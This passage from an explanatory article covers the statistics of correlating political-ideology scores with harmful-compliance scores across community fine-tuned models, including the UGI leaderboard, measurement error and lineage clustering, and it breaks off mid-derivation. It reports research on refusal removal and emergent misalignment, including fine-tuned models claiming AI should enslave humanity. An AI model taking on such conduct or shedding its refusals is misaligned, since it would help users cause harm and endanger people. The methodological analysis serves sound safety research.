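# What correlations between ideology scores and harmful compliance across community fine-tuned models can and cannot show

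## The two scores, the models and the question

A large language model is a program that continues text, and what it writes depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then alter the model, and many people do so to give it a specialism, a personality or a political leaning, or to stop it from declining requests. Thousands of these altered models are available on public websites, and a tester can put the same questions to all of them. The tester can give each model one score for political ideology and another for willingness to carry out harmful requests, then compute the correlation between the two scores. The correlation is much harder to interpret than to compute, partly because the models are related to one another and partly because people use a single coefficient to support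 different claims.

### How one model becomes many

A base model is the model that its original developer released and from which others are derived. It can be a raw text predictor or a model that already holds a conversation. Before releasing a conversational model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Later training can undo this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews studies in which refusals weakened after further training, in some cases on harmless data.

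A community fine-tune is a released model that an individual or small group has trained further or edited, and then published. The data and procedure together are the recipe, and the same recipe is often used for many models. The dataset can be small. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, changed the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers.

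A merge combines the weights of two or more existing models, for instance by averaging them, without any new training. Refusal removal is any modification intended to stop a model from declining requests. Some people train the model on examples that answer requests it used to decline, and others edit the weights directly. The definition includes intention because a model fine-tuned for cooking or accounting may lose some of its refusals by accident, and a compliance test will not distinguish the two cases.

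People publish these models on a model hub, a website that stores each model's weights with a page describing it. The main hub is Hugging Face, which hosts over three million models of all kinds, according to its *Hub documentation*. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the page has a field for the model's parent, or parents if it is a merge. Uploaders can leave this field empty.

A base model and all the models derived from it form a lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws lineages as family trees. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Only five of its eighteen direct children are fine-tunes. The others are quantizations, copies that store the same weights at lower precision so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run. The number of published models can therefore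 be much larger than the number that differ in any interesting way.

### How a tester produces the scores

An ideology score is a number that places a model's answers, usually to a questionnaire, on a political scale. The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, a public quiz of 62 statements about markets, authority and social norms. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to run it, in which each statement goes to the model in a separate request with no memory of the others, so that no answer can affect the next. Researchers then convert the answers to numbers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) uses a similar quiz of 70 items, where the five possible answers are scored from −2 to 2 and the items contribute to four separate axes.

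Suppose a questionnaire includes the invented item "Public libraries should charge a small fee for each loan." If agreement counts as pro-market, a model that strongly agrees gets 2 on this item and a model that mildly disagrees gets −1. The model's economic score is its average over the economic items. Which end of the scale is positive is a convention, so readers can't interpret the sign of a later correlation unless the tester states which was chosen. Some researchers skip the questionnaire and let the model write freely. Graham and colleagues did this and had a second language model, the judge, place each reply on the political scale. Both methods produce noisy scores. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open models in 14 languages, found that wording, language and answer format could each change the result.

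Harmful compliance is the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) took the requests from AdvBench, a public list of 500 instructions on topics such as cybercrime, threats and misinformation. A judge model read each reply and counted the instruction as executed if the reply made a reasonable attempt at it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used 35 questions from HarmBench, another public list, and sorted the replies into refusals and compliance.

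A harmless stand-in for such a request might be "Write a note from a parent excusing a child from gym class because of a cold the child does not have." A reply that contains the note counts as compliance, while one that declines or offers only to help the child talk to the teacher counts as refusal. A model that carries out 120 of 400 requests has a harmful compliance score of 0.30.

### Why the two might move together

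Experiments on how training changes a model beyond the subject it was trained on give a reason to suspect a link between library fees and forged notes, though nothing in the two procedures connects them. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, with no other instruction. According to Kaplan's summary, the models became misaligned on questions unrelated to code, claiming for example that AI should enslave humanity. This effect, in which narrow training makes a model's conduct broadly worse, is called emergent misalignment.

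The size of the effect varies a great deal. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 percent. Kaplan cites a test of nine open models trained on insecure code in which the rate was only 0.68 percent, against 0.07 percent for the unmodified models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies within a single model, with harmlessness scores that can run from 73 on one question to 99 on another. They also raise the possibility that part of the effect is forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier safety training.

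Fine-tuning can also shift harmful compliance. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and found that training on the harmful advice moved their behaviour toward complying with harmful requests far more than training on correct advice did.

Ideology spreads in a similar way. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned right, and separately on the same questions with answers that leaned left. Each model shifted in the expected direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while its score on a test of school mathematics changed by no more than one percentage point. The right-trained model produced extreme content in 28 percent of its responses to open questions of the form "What do you think about" some group, while the original model produced none.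 A smaller open model, Gemma-3 12B, shifted in the same directions but much less.

Together, these findings raise the possibility that a model's expressed values and its willingness to help with harm belong to one general character, which training changes as a whole. If so, customizing a model's ideology could also make it less safe. A newspaper that wants a conservative assistant, or a union that wants a progressive one, might unintentionally get a model that is also more willing to help with fraud.

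However, the evidence does not directly link political ideology to harmful compliance. Graham and colleagues counted extreme opinions, not harmful requests carried out. Arora and colleagues did measure refusals, but they trained eight open models toward each of fifteen values, none of which is a political ideology. Training toward empathy, honesty and legality raised the refusal rate, while training toward violence and deception lowered it, roughly as one would guess. But creativity lowered it more than violence did.

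*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers a topic closer to politics. It studies 154 fine-tunes of one Llama-2 model, trained toward different profiles of human values. Models trained to value power were more harmful on hate speech and less harmful on deception and privacy violation. So even if values and compliance are connected, an overall compliance score may average effects of opposite sign, and there is no strong reason to expect its correlation with a left–right score to be positive rather than negative.

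### The correlation coefficient

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. Write $x_i$ for the ideology score of model $i$, $y_i$ for its harmful compliance, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages over all $n$ models. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator is large and positive when models above average on one score tend to be above average on the other. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

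Suppose four invented models have ideology scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, with higher meaning further right, and compliance of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0 and 0.3, the numerator is 0.9, the denominator is 1, and $r$ is 0.9. Now suppose the compliance figures are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The models at both political extremes comply far more than the moderate ones, yet $r$ is exactly zero, because the coefficient measures only straight-line relations. Real models could show this second pattern. In experiments by Graham and colleagues, the right-trained economics model and the left-trained model both became more extreme on prompts probing hard-left views and on prompts probing hard-right views.

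A coefficient from a sample is an estimate, and its standard error measures how much it would vary from one sample to another. When the true correlation is near zero and the models are independent of one another, the standard error is approximately $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 400 models it is 0.05, so a coefficient of 0.3 would be six standard errors from zero and very hard to attribute to chance. With the four invented models it is 0.5, and almost any result is compatible with no relation. Models that share an ancestor may not be independent, so the formula may not apply to them.

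In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) inferred how 28 models prioritize sixteen values from the models' choices in invented dilemmas. They correlated each priority with the models' published HarmBench scores, on which higher means safer, using Spearman's coefficient (Pearson's computed on ranks). The correlation was 0.51 for privacy and −0.48 for care. The approximate standard error for 28 models is 0.19, so the privacy correlation is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. Six of the sixteen values passed the conventional 5 percent threshold, compared with about one expected by chance. That is decent evidence of some association, although the 28 include close relatives, such as three sizes of GPT-4.1, which the standard error formula treats as independent.

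Even a large and precise correlation can arise without either score affecting the other if the two share a common cause, called a confounder. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant mortality. Women who smoke also differ from those who do not in diet, alcohol consumption and access to prenatal care, each of which affects infant mortality.

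Something similar could happen with community fine-tunes. Graham and colleagues found that even their politically balanced economics data moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. Suppose that more training of this kind moves a model further right and also overwrites more of its refusal behavior. Right-leaning scores would then correlate with high compliance across many models, and the amount of training would explain the whole correlation. Changing the politics of the data while holding the amount of training fixed would not change compliance.

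### Three claims for one number

Hernán and colleagues divide data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference. A correlation between ideology and compliance can be used for any of the three, but their requirements differ sharply.

The descriptive claim is that, among the fine-tunes on a given list on a given date, those that scored further right complied more (or less). It requires scores accurate enough to rank the models and a definite statement of which models are on the list. If the tester measured every model on the list, the correlation coefficient for that list needs a standard error only to account for noise in the scores. If the list is meant to represent the whole hub, the tester also has to know how models got onto it. Confounding does not make the descriptive claim false. If heavily trained models both lean right and comply more, right-leaning models still comply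 more.

The predictive claim is that a model's ideology score can be used to estimate how it will behave before anyone has tested it for compliance. This claim also doesn't depend on causes. It does require that the new model come from the same sort of population as the old ones, and that someone check the predictions on models that weren't used to compute the coefficient. Chiu and colleagues present their correlations as a way to predict risky behaviour, but the coefficients describe only the 28 models used to compute them.

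Prediction also requires a stronger correlation than people tend to suppose. With a correlation of 0.3, knowing the ideology score reduces the typical error of a straight-line forecast of compliance by less than 5 percent. A tester who has the new model can usually run the harmful requests on it directly, so a forecast from ideology is useful mainly for harms that have no test yet.

The causal claim is that changing a model's ideology would change its compliance, and this is the claim that bears on whether the change makes the model less safe. Predictive success does not establish it. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this point about data analysis in general. Hernán and colleagues note that a previous hospital stay helps predict which heart patients will die, but this does not mean that hospitals could prevent deaths by refusing to admit them.

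To support the causal claim from published models, an analyst has to know what the confounders are, measure them and adjust for them. Adjusting for every available variable without that knowledge can give misleading results. For example, birthweight is correlated with both smoking and infant mortality, but smoking itself lowers birthweight, and analysts who adjust for it can wrongly conclude that smoking protects small babies. Adjusting for a model's readiness to decline ordinary, harmless requests may cause the same problem if ideological training affects harmful compliance by changing that readiness.

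Anyone making the causal claim also has to specify how they would change the model's ideology. Graham and colleagues obtained nearly the same average leftward shift from 50 workplace-advice answers as from 200 left-leaning economics answers, and a weaker shift when they rewrote the economics answers in a chatty assistant's tone. Two methods may therefore produce the same ideology score but quite different compliance, in which case "changing the model's ideology" could mean more than one intervention.

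An experiment can avoid much of this problem by training left, right and balanced versions of a single base model on the same questions with the same procedure. It would repeat the training several times and run the harmful requests on all the versions. Graham and colleagues did the first part when they trained GPT-4.1 on left, right and balanced answers to the same economics questions, but they did not score the resulting models for harmful compliance. The makers of models on a hub, by contrast, choose the base model, data and purpose for their own reasons, and any of those choices can change both scores.

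## The UGI Leaderboard: error in the two scores

The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard is a public table on Hugging Face that ranks models by how much they know about sensitive subjects and how willing they are to share it. An individual posting as DontPlanToEnd runs it and was still updating it in 2026. Its W/10 column scores willingness out of ten, and its Political Lean column places each model between left and right. These columns are close to measures of compliance and ideology, so someone curious about the correlation between the two may not need to test any models, and can compute it from the table in a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

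No published study appears to have correlated these columns, but users have compared them informally. When the version with the political score came out in January 2025, SicariusSicariiStuff praised it in *The new leader is fantastic!*, and another user replied that their own favorite models ranked very high and leaned close to neutral. The reply is one person's impression of a few models at the top of the table.

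The closest published work is *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which gave 26 models three political questionnaires and then had them rate the bias of 1,063 news articles. A model's ideology did not significantly predict its rating errors. But rating news is very different from helping with fraud, and about 96 percent of the models fell in the same left-libertarian quadrant, so there was little ideological variation that could have predicted errors.

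### The two columns

The W/10 questions are a subset of the leaderboard's larger private test. DontPlanToEnd explained to Hampetiudo in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10* that they were the questions that best ranked models by willingness. In the 2024 version, a model lost points for refusing, departing from its instructions or adding an ethical disclaimer. W/10 therefore measures something slightly different from harmful compliance. A model that writes the false gym note and then adds a paragraph about honesty has complied, but it would lose points for the added paragraph.

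The larger test also covered offensive jokes and political controversies. If W/10 includes questions of this kind, a progressive model could score low on willingness because its political leaning leads it to refuse offensive jokes. The two scores would then partly measure the same thing, and that overlap alone would produce some correlation between them.

DontPlanToEnd described the plan for the political score in late 2024, in a discussion thread called *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*. The first idea was to use the Political Compass, because it is the best-known quiz. Users asked for more axes. According to the code in *Update app.py*, the redesigned leaderboard shows twelve, each as a percentage, next to the single Political Lean figure.

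To reduce many axes to one number, someone has to decide which end of each axis counts as left. A user in the thread proposed combining five axes of a similar quiz, including globalist versus isolationist. DontPlanToEnd had doubts about axes like that one because political sides can swap positions on them over time. Two reasonable people could therefore compute different left–right scores from the same answers.

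Models are often added to the table because someone asks, as zelk12 did in *Eval Request* for a merge of their own, so the list has no fixed length.

Refusals lower W/10 directly. They can also leave a model without a political score, because a model that doesn't complete the quiz has no answers to score. The code in *Update app.py* leaves a missing political score blank. If the blanks belong mainly to models that refused the quiz, a correlation over the remaining rows omits some of the models most likely to refuse, and readers can't detect the omission from the coefficient.

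### Eleven questions

In the 2024 thread, the user AphidHf noticed that the published W/10 values were all rounded multiples of 10/11 and inferred that the score was based on 11 questions. A model with one failure would get 9.1, and a model with two would get 8.2. Another user quoted a score of 8.5, which 11 pass-or-fail questions can't produce, so some questions may have allowed partial credit. DontPlanToEnd did not dispute the count of 11 but planned to add questions, so it may not apply to the current version.

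AphidHf wanted the leaderboard to show a margin of error. Suppose a model would carry out a share $p$ of all the requests that the test might have included, and the tester draws $n$ of them at random. The standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.8$ and $n = 11$, the standard error is 0.12, or 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. A model that complies with 80 percent of requests has about a 9 percent chance ($0.8^{11}$) of passing all eleven and appearing fully uncensored. AphidHf recommended the Wilson interval, a range for the true share that behaves well in small samples. For a perfect score, the lower end of the interval is $11/(11+1.96^2)$, or 0.74, so a score of 10 is compatible with a model that declines a quarter of requests. According to AphidHf, nobody could tell scores of 10, 9.1 and 8.2 apart.

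DontPlanToEnd was puzzled by the request and did not see what the standard deviation would measure. The leaderboard did not use random samples, every model got the same questions, and the settings were nearly deterministic, so a model usually gave the same answer if asked twice.

Each of them is right about a different question. The scores have hardly any error as a measure of which model did better on these eleven items. AphidHf had suggested asking each question eight times, but conceded that this would add nothing under deterministic settings. People use the leaderboard, though, to learn how a model will treat requests in general, and for that purpose the eleven items are a sample, whatever the settings. AphidHf illustrated this by imagining a second DontPlanToEnd who writes a new test on the same topics, and asking how many of the models that scored 9.1 would score 10 on it.

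The shared questions matter more for a correlation than AphidHf acknowledged. If the eleven are easy, every model's score goes up, and adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. But questions that suit some models better than others can distort it. If two models would each carry out 80 percent of all requests, but one declines anything about drugs and the other anything about gambling, a test with three drug questions and none about gambling would give the first 7.3 and the second 10. Giving every model the same questions does not remove that error, and deterministic settings only reproduce it on each run.

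### How random error weakens a correlation

Write the observed ideology score as $x = t_x + e_x$ and the observed compliance score as $y = t_y + e_y$. Here $t$ is the true score, meaning the average a model would get over every version of the test that the tester might have written, and $e$ is the error on this version. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

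$$\rho_x = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t_x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

and likewise $\rho_y$ for compliance. Assume that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Then they add nothing to the covariance, so $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(t_x,t_y)$. They do add to the variances, since $\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}(t_x)/\rho_x$. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

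$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation. Random error pulls a correlation toward zero without changing its sign.

The formula requires the reliability of W/10, which depends on both the number of questions and how much the models differ. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 across models and, for simplicity, that the error variance is 0.0145, its value at a rate of 0.8. The reliability is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0145), or 0.73. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the reliability of the same eleven questions is only 0.41.

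The table shows this calculation for a true correlation of 0.5 and an assumed reliability of 0.8 for the ideology score. The last two rows use 400 questions, AphidHf's estimate of the number needed to measure a model's rate to within about five percentage points.

| Questions | Standard deviation of true rates | Reliability of willingness score | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
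| 11 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 44 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 44 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Eleven questions are thus too few to rank individual models reliably, but they may be enough to detect a correlation across hundreds of models, provided the models differ a lot. An analyst could also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by $\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}$, but this requires estimates of both reliabilities. Outsiders can't estimate the willingness test's reliability by splitting it into halves or writing a matching second version, because the questions are private.

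### How shared error creates one

The derivation assumed that the two errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when both scores come from the same copy of a model answering prompts. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with any statement, and a model can show the same tendency. Such a model would agree with the statements on a political quiz and comply with the requests on a willingness test. Removing a model's refusals can also raise its rate of agreement.

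Whether a habit of agreeing shifts a model's ideology score depends on the balance of statements in the quiz. In a hypothetical quiz of 20 statements, each right-wing answer scores 1, each left-wing answer scores −1, and the final score is the average. If agreeing is the right-wing answer to 14 statements and the left-wing answer to 6, a model that agrees with everything scores (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4. It looks moderately right-wing although it has expressed no consistent view. With ten statements each way, the same model would score zero.

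Let $a$ be a model's tendency to agree, and suppose that it is unrelated to the true scores. Then

$$x = t_x + b_x a + e_x \qquad y = t_y + b_y a + e_y$$

where $b_x$ and $b_y$ give the strength and direction of its effect on each score. The covariance is now

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(t_x,t_y) + b_x b_y \mathrm{Var}(a)$$

and the second term remains when the first is zero. If agreement accounts for a share $s_x$ of the variance in ideology scores and $s_y$ of the variance in compliance scores, the spurious correlation has size $\sqrt{s_x s_y}$. With 30 percent of each, it is 0.3, and testing more models would only make the wrong answer more precise. If most statements in the quiz were worded the other way, the correlation would be −0.3.

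If going along with the user is an error in the ideology score, that score partly measures willingness, and the two scores correlate partly because both measure willingness. This is true even if going along with the user is not an error in $y$, since it is arguably what a willingness score should measure.

Other habits could also affect both scores. DontPlanToEnd planned to automate the tests by telling models to answer in a set format that a program could find. A model that follows formats poorly could then lose points for willingness and also give erratic answers to the quiz. A tester can check for at least the agreement habit by posing each political statement and its opposite to see whether the model agrees with both.

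### Neutral answers

During the same discussion, DontPlanToEnd considered removing "Neutral/Unsure" from the political quiz because some models might use it to avoid taking the test. Avoiding questions this way can bias a model's score as well as add noise. Suppose a model's opinions would put it at −0.5 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), but it answers "neutral" to 60 percent of the items. If neutral counts as zero, its score is −0.2. If most models lean left, as nearly all of those that Sakhawat and colleagues tested did, the models that avoid the most questions will score closest to the center and therefore appear further right than the rest. These models probably also have low W/10, so scores further right would correlate with unwillingness even if opinions and willingness were unrelated.

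TokenFeed's *Silence is a political stance* gives a second-hand account of a more extreme case, from one enthusiast's 98-question benchmark. When models could formally opt out of questions, GPT-5.3 opted out of all of them and scored as the most right-authoritarian model in the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 scored left-libertarian when it had to answer every question, but moved into the right-authoritarian region when it could opt out and declined 32. The account gives little detail, but GPT-5.3 answered no questions and so expressed no right-wing views. Its position can only reflect how the benchmark scores an opt-out.

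Requiring an answer avoids this problem. DontPlanToEnd found that GPT and Claude did not refuse when the system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model before the conversation, demanded one of four answers from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". But a model with no settled view still has to pick a side, and its choice may depend on the wording or on a habit of agreeing. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work by Röttger and colleagues found that answers flip when models have to use the multiple-choice format. Dropping the neutral option is probably still better for this leaderboard, because an error that tracks refusal distorts the correlation between ideology scores and harmful compliance, but it makes balanced wording more important.

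### What moves a Political Compass score

Kamal and colleagues also ran their own large experiment on what makes Political Compass scores vary. They fine-tuned four small open models, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families, separately on each of eight datasets. The datasets covered four tasks, such as summarization and question answering, with one politically charged and one neutral dataset per task. With the four originals, this made 36 models. Each was meant to take the test 80 times, under ten wordings of the instructions and eight combinations of decoding settings, which control how a program picks the next word from the model's probabilities. The researchers discarded tests in which a fine-tuned model failed to answer some items, leaving 2,693 of a possible 2,880.

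Decoding settings had little effect on the scores, which supports DontPlanToEnd's lack of concern about random variation between runs. The wording of the instructions clearly affected the economic score and affected the social score less consistently. For Mistral, and for Gemma's economic score, the effect of wording also depended on whether the model had been fine-tuned. This kind of error does not cancel out of a correlation, because it shifts some models more than others.

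Fine-tuning also moved the scores, and whether the data was political made surprisingly little difference. Neutral data shifted scores significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons and political data in 24, where each comparison is one combination of model, task and axis. Repeating one of the training runs with different random seeds did not significantly change the results.

These counts ignore the size and direction of the shifts, so they do not prove that political content is irrelevant. In the classification task, for example, neutral data gave only a marginal result for Gemma's social score, while political data gave a very strong one. Graham and colleagues wrote training answers that leaned one way or the other and found shifts in the matching direction. The safer conclusion is that a model's political score can change even without training on politics.

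Many makers of the community fine-tunes on the leaderboard wanted better fiction or role-play and gave no thought to politics. Their training can still change a model's Political Lean score, and if it also makes the model refuse less, it confounds the correlation between the two scores.

### Stable scores and valid scores

Sakhawat and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about wording. They gave the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values questionnaires to seven of their models, using ten different introductory prompts. The model accounted for between 90 and 98 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the axis, and the prompt for less than 2 percent.

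Both studies took their prompts from Röttger and colleagues, so the wordings are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The choice of models probably explains more of it, because the share of variance due to the model depends on how much the models differ. Suppose that rewording a prompt moves scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the models come from different companies and their scores have a standard deviation of 3, the model accounts for 97 percent of the variance. If they are fine-tunes of one base model and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, it accounts for half. Kamal and colleagues looked for differences between versions of the same small model, where a modest effect of wording is easy to detect and large in comparison. Small models may also be more sensitive to wording. A figure above 0.90 from seven well-known models therefore doesn't guarantee reliable scores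 for hundreds of closely related fine-tunes.

A score can be reliable, meaning that repeating the test gives the same result, without being valid, meaning that it measures the trait it is named for. For example, if we scored models by the average length of their answers, we would get nearly the same ranking every time but learn nothing about their politics. One way to check validity is to see whether different tests of the same trait agree.

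Sakhawat and colleagues made this check across their questionnaires. The economic axis of the Political Compass correlated at 0.92 with that of 8Values and at 0.91 with that of SapplyValues, so the economic axes passed. The social axis of the Compass, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, correlated at 0.03 with the authority axis of SapplyValues. It correlated much more strongly with the SapplyValues axis for cultural progressivism, though the paper gives the size of that correlation as both 0.64 and 0.72.

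The same problem appeared when they compared the raw Llama-3-8B with the version trained to follow instructions. On the Compass, the instruction-trained version was 3.3 points less libertarian. On SapplyValues, its authority score was unchanged and its progressivism score was 2.2 points higher. The two quizzes therefore lead to different conclusions about whether instruction training makes a model more authoritarian.

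A correlation between W/10 and the Compass social axis would also be hard to interpret. The axis may mostly reflect attitudes to tradition, so the correlation would not by itself show that authoritarian models are more (or less) willing to do harm. A correlation with an economic axis would be easier to interpret, since three questionnaires measure roughly the same economic axis.

High reliability does not rule out agreement bias, because a stable bias counts as part of the true score. A model that agrees with everything will do so on every run, so its habit will look like a real difference between models. Correcting for attenuation then inflates the effect of the bias. If a shared tendency to agree has produced a correlation of 0.3 between scores with reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.8, the correction raises it to 0.39. It would be better to score the models again with a quiz that has equal numbers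 of left-wing and right-wing statements, and see how much of the correlation remains.

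## The Open LLM Leaderboard: clustering by base model

Even with accurate scores, a tester has to know how many independent models a leaderboard contains. Fine-tunes of one base model start from the same weights and may have similar ideology and compliance scores, but the standard error formula $1/\sqrt{n}$ assumes they are independent. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a now-archived Hugging Face ranking, gives some idea of how much this matters. It has no ideology or compliance scores, but it covers thousands of open models, many of them community fine-tunes, all tested on the same six benchmarks of instruction-following, mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

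### One leaderboard, several patterns

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, analysed 4,576 models from this leaderboard. The leaderboard's "base model" column usually names another fine-tune instead of the original model, so they inferred the base from each model's name or, failing that, from its architecture and number of weights. They identified a base for 3,360 models and left the others unassigned.

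They then used principal component analysis to examine how the six benchmark scores vary together. This method finds the few weighted combinations of scores, called components, along which models differ most. Across the whole leaderboard, three components accounted for about 97 percent of the variance. This result alone does not show that a single pattern describes all the models.

Jin and colleagues got different results when they repeated the analysis separately for the eight most common base models. The three main components for each base define a subspace, the set of score profiles that combinations of those components can produce. Jin and colleagues measured the distance between these subspaces, where zero means that they coincide. Five bases (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) were within 0.03 of one another. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were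 between 0.23 and 0.36 away from those five. A shared developer doesn't explain the grouping, since Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B come from different companies and were only 0.05 apart, while Qwen2.5-0.5B was far from the larger Qwen2.5 models.

The base model may not be the whole explanation. Models uploaded in 2023 also differed from those uploaded in 2024, by 0.26, and the popularity of base models changes over time, so the effects of base model and upload year are hard to separate.

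Base models that share a subspace may still differ in how two benchmarks are related. Jin and colleagues trained four base models on the same instruction-following data and measured the change in their mathematics scores. The score rose from 0.23 to 0.28 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.29 to 0.32 for Qwen2.5-14B. It stayed at 0.05 for Llama-3-8B, which shares its subspace with both Qwen models, and fell from 0.13 to 0.12 for Gemma-2-9B. The changes are small, but they suggest that the same training can link two abilities in one lineage and not in another.

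This is a problem for a pooled correlation, which is calculated across all models regardless of lineage. If every lineage has the same averages and the same spread of scores, the pooled correlation is the average of the correlations within lineages, weighted by their number of models. For example, if ideology and compliance correlate at 0.4 among 300 fine-tunes of one base and at −0.4 among 100 fine-tunes of another, the pooled correlation is 0.2, which describes neither lineage. If the two counts were swapped, it would be −0.2, with no change in how any model behaves.

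Grouping models by a property other than their base model can hide differences between bases. Jin and colleagues divided models into four groups by size and by the amount of text used to train their bases. Three of the groups had almost identical subspaces, within 0.02 of one another. But one of those three combined fine-tunes of Llama-2-70B with fine-tunes of a Mixtral model, and the subspaces of those two bases were 0.35 apart.

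Pooling fine-tunes of different base models can also make predictions worse. In another test, Jin and colleagues hid about half the Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes' scores on three of the six benchmarks and estimated them from the remaining scores, using either the whole leaderboard or only the 332 fine-tunes of that base. They repeated this for all 20 possible choices of three benchmarks, and the smaller dataset gave the lower error in 19. In one case, the error fell from 12.4 points to 7.0. A forecast of compliance from ideology might likewise be more accurate with a few hundred fine-tunes of the same base model than with thousands of unrelated models, but this would need testing.

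### Related models make the same mistakes

Models also resemble each other in their individual answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models from the same leaderboard answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3 percent of the time on average, compared with the 12.7 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

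Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. After adjustment for size, accuracy and some other features, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement and sharing an architecture added 7.6. But two models can share an architecture without sharing any weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and sorted them into six unrelated family trees. The effect of a common base model could therefore be larger than 7.6 points.

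Pairs of models with different developers and architectures still gave the same wrong answer on roughly 40 percent of the questions both got wrong, and agreement was higher when both models were accurate. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Still, the result suggests that even models from separate lineages are not fully independent.

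The regression's standard errors are probably too small because it treats 60,726 pairs of models as independent observations. The pairs come from 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs. The estimated effects are large enough that this probably doesn't change the main finding.

Shared mistakes matter for ideology scores because they do not average out within a lineage. If a base model tends to get doubly negated statements backwards, its fine-tunes will probably do the same. If fifty fine-tunes inherit this error and take a political quiz with several such statements, it will shift all fifty ideology scores in the same direction.

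### The intraclass correlation

To calculate how much information the related models provide, an analyst needs a measure of how alike they are. The intraclass correlation is the share of a score's variance that lies between lineages. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, derive it from a simple model that splits each observation into a part common to its group and a part of its own. For the ideology score of model $i$ in lineage $g$, this gives

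$$x_{ig} = \mu + \alpha_g + \varepsilon_{ig}, \qquad \rho_x = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_g$ is the lineage's departure from it, and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ is the model's departure from its lineage. The two variances are $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. (The symbol $\rho$ stood for reliability in the discussion of measurement error, which is a different quantity.)

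A model's base does not help predict its ideology score if $\rho_x$ is 0, and all fine-tunes of a base have the same score if it is 1. The intraclass correlation is also the ordinary correlation between the scores of two models picked at random from the same lineage.

Ideology and compliance can have very different intraclass correlations. If most fine-tuners ignore politics, models may keep much of their base's political score, which would make $\rho_x$ high. If some fine-tuners in every lineage remove refusals and others keep them, compliance will vary a lot among models with the same base, and $\rho_y$ will be low. An analyst can estimate both correlations by splitting each score's variance into between-lineage and within-lineage parts.

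### How many models are 400 models worth?

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give the same precision as the related models in the sample. For a correlation, it follows from a short calculation. Put both scores in standard units, with an average of zero and a variance of one. The correlation is then the average of the products $x_i y_i$. If ideology and compliance are in fact unrelated, its variance is approximately

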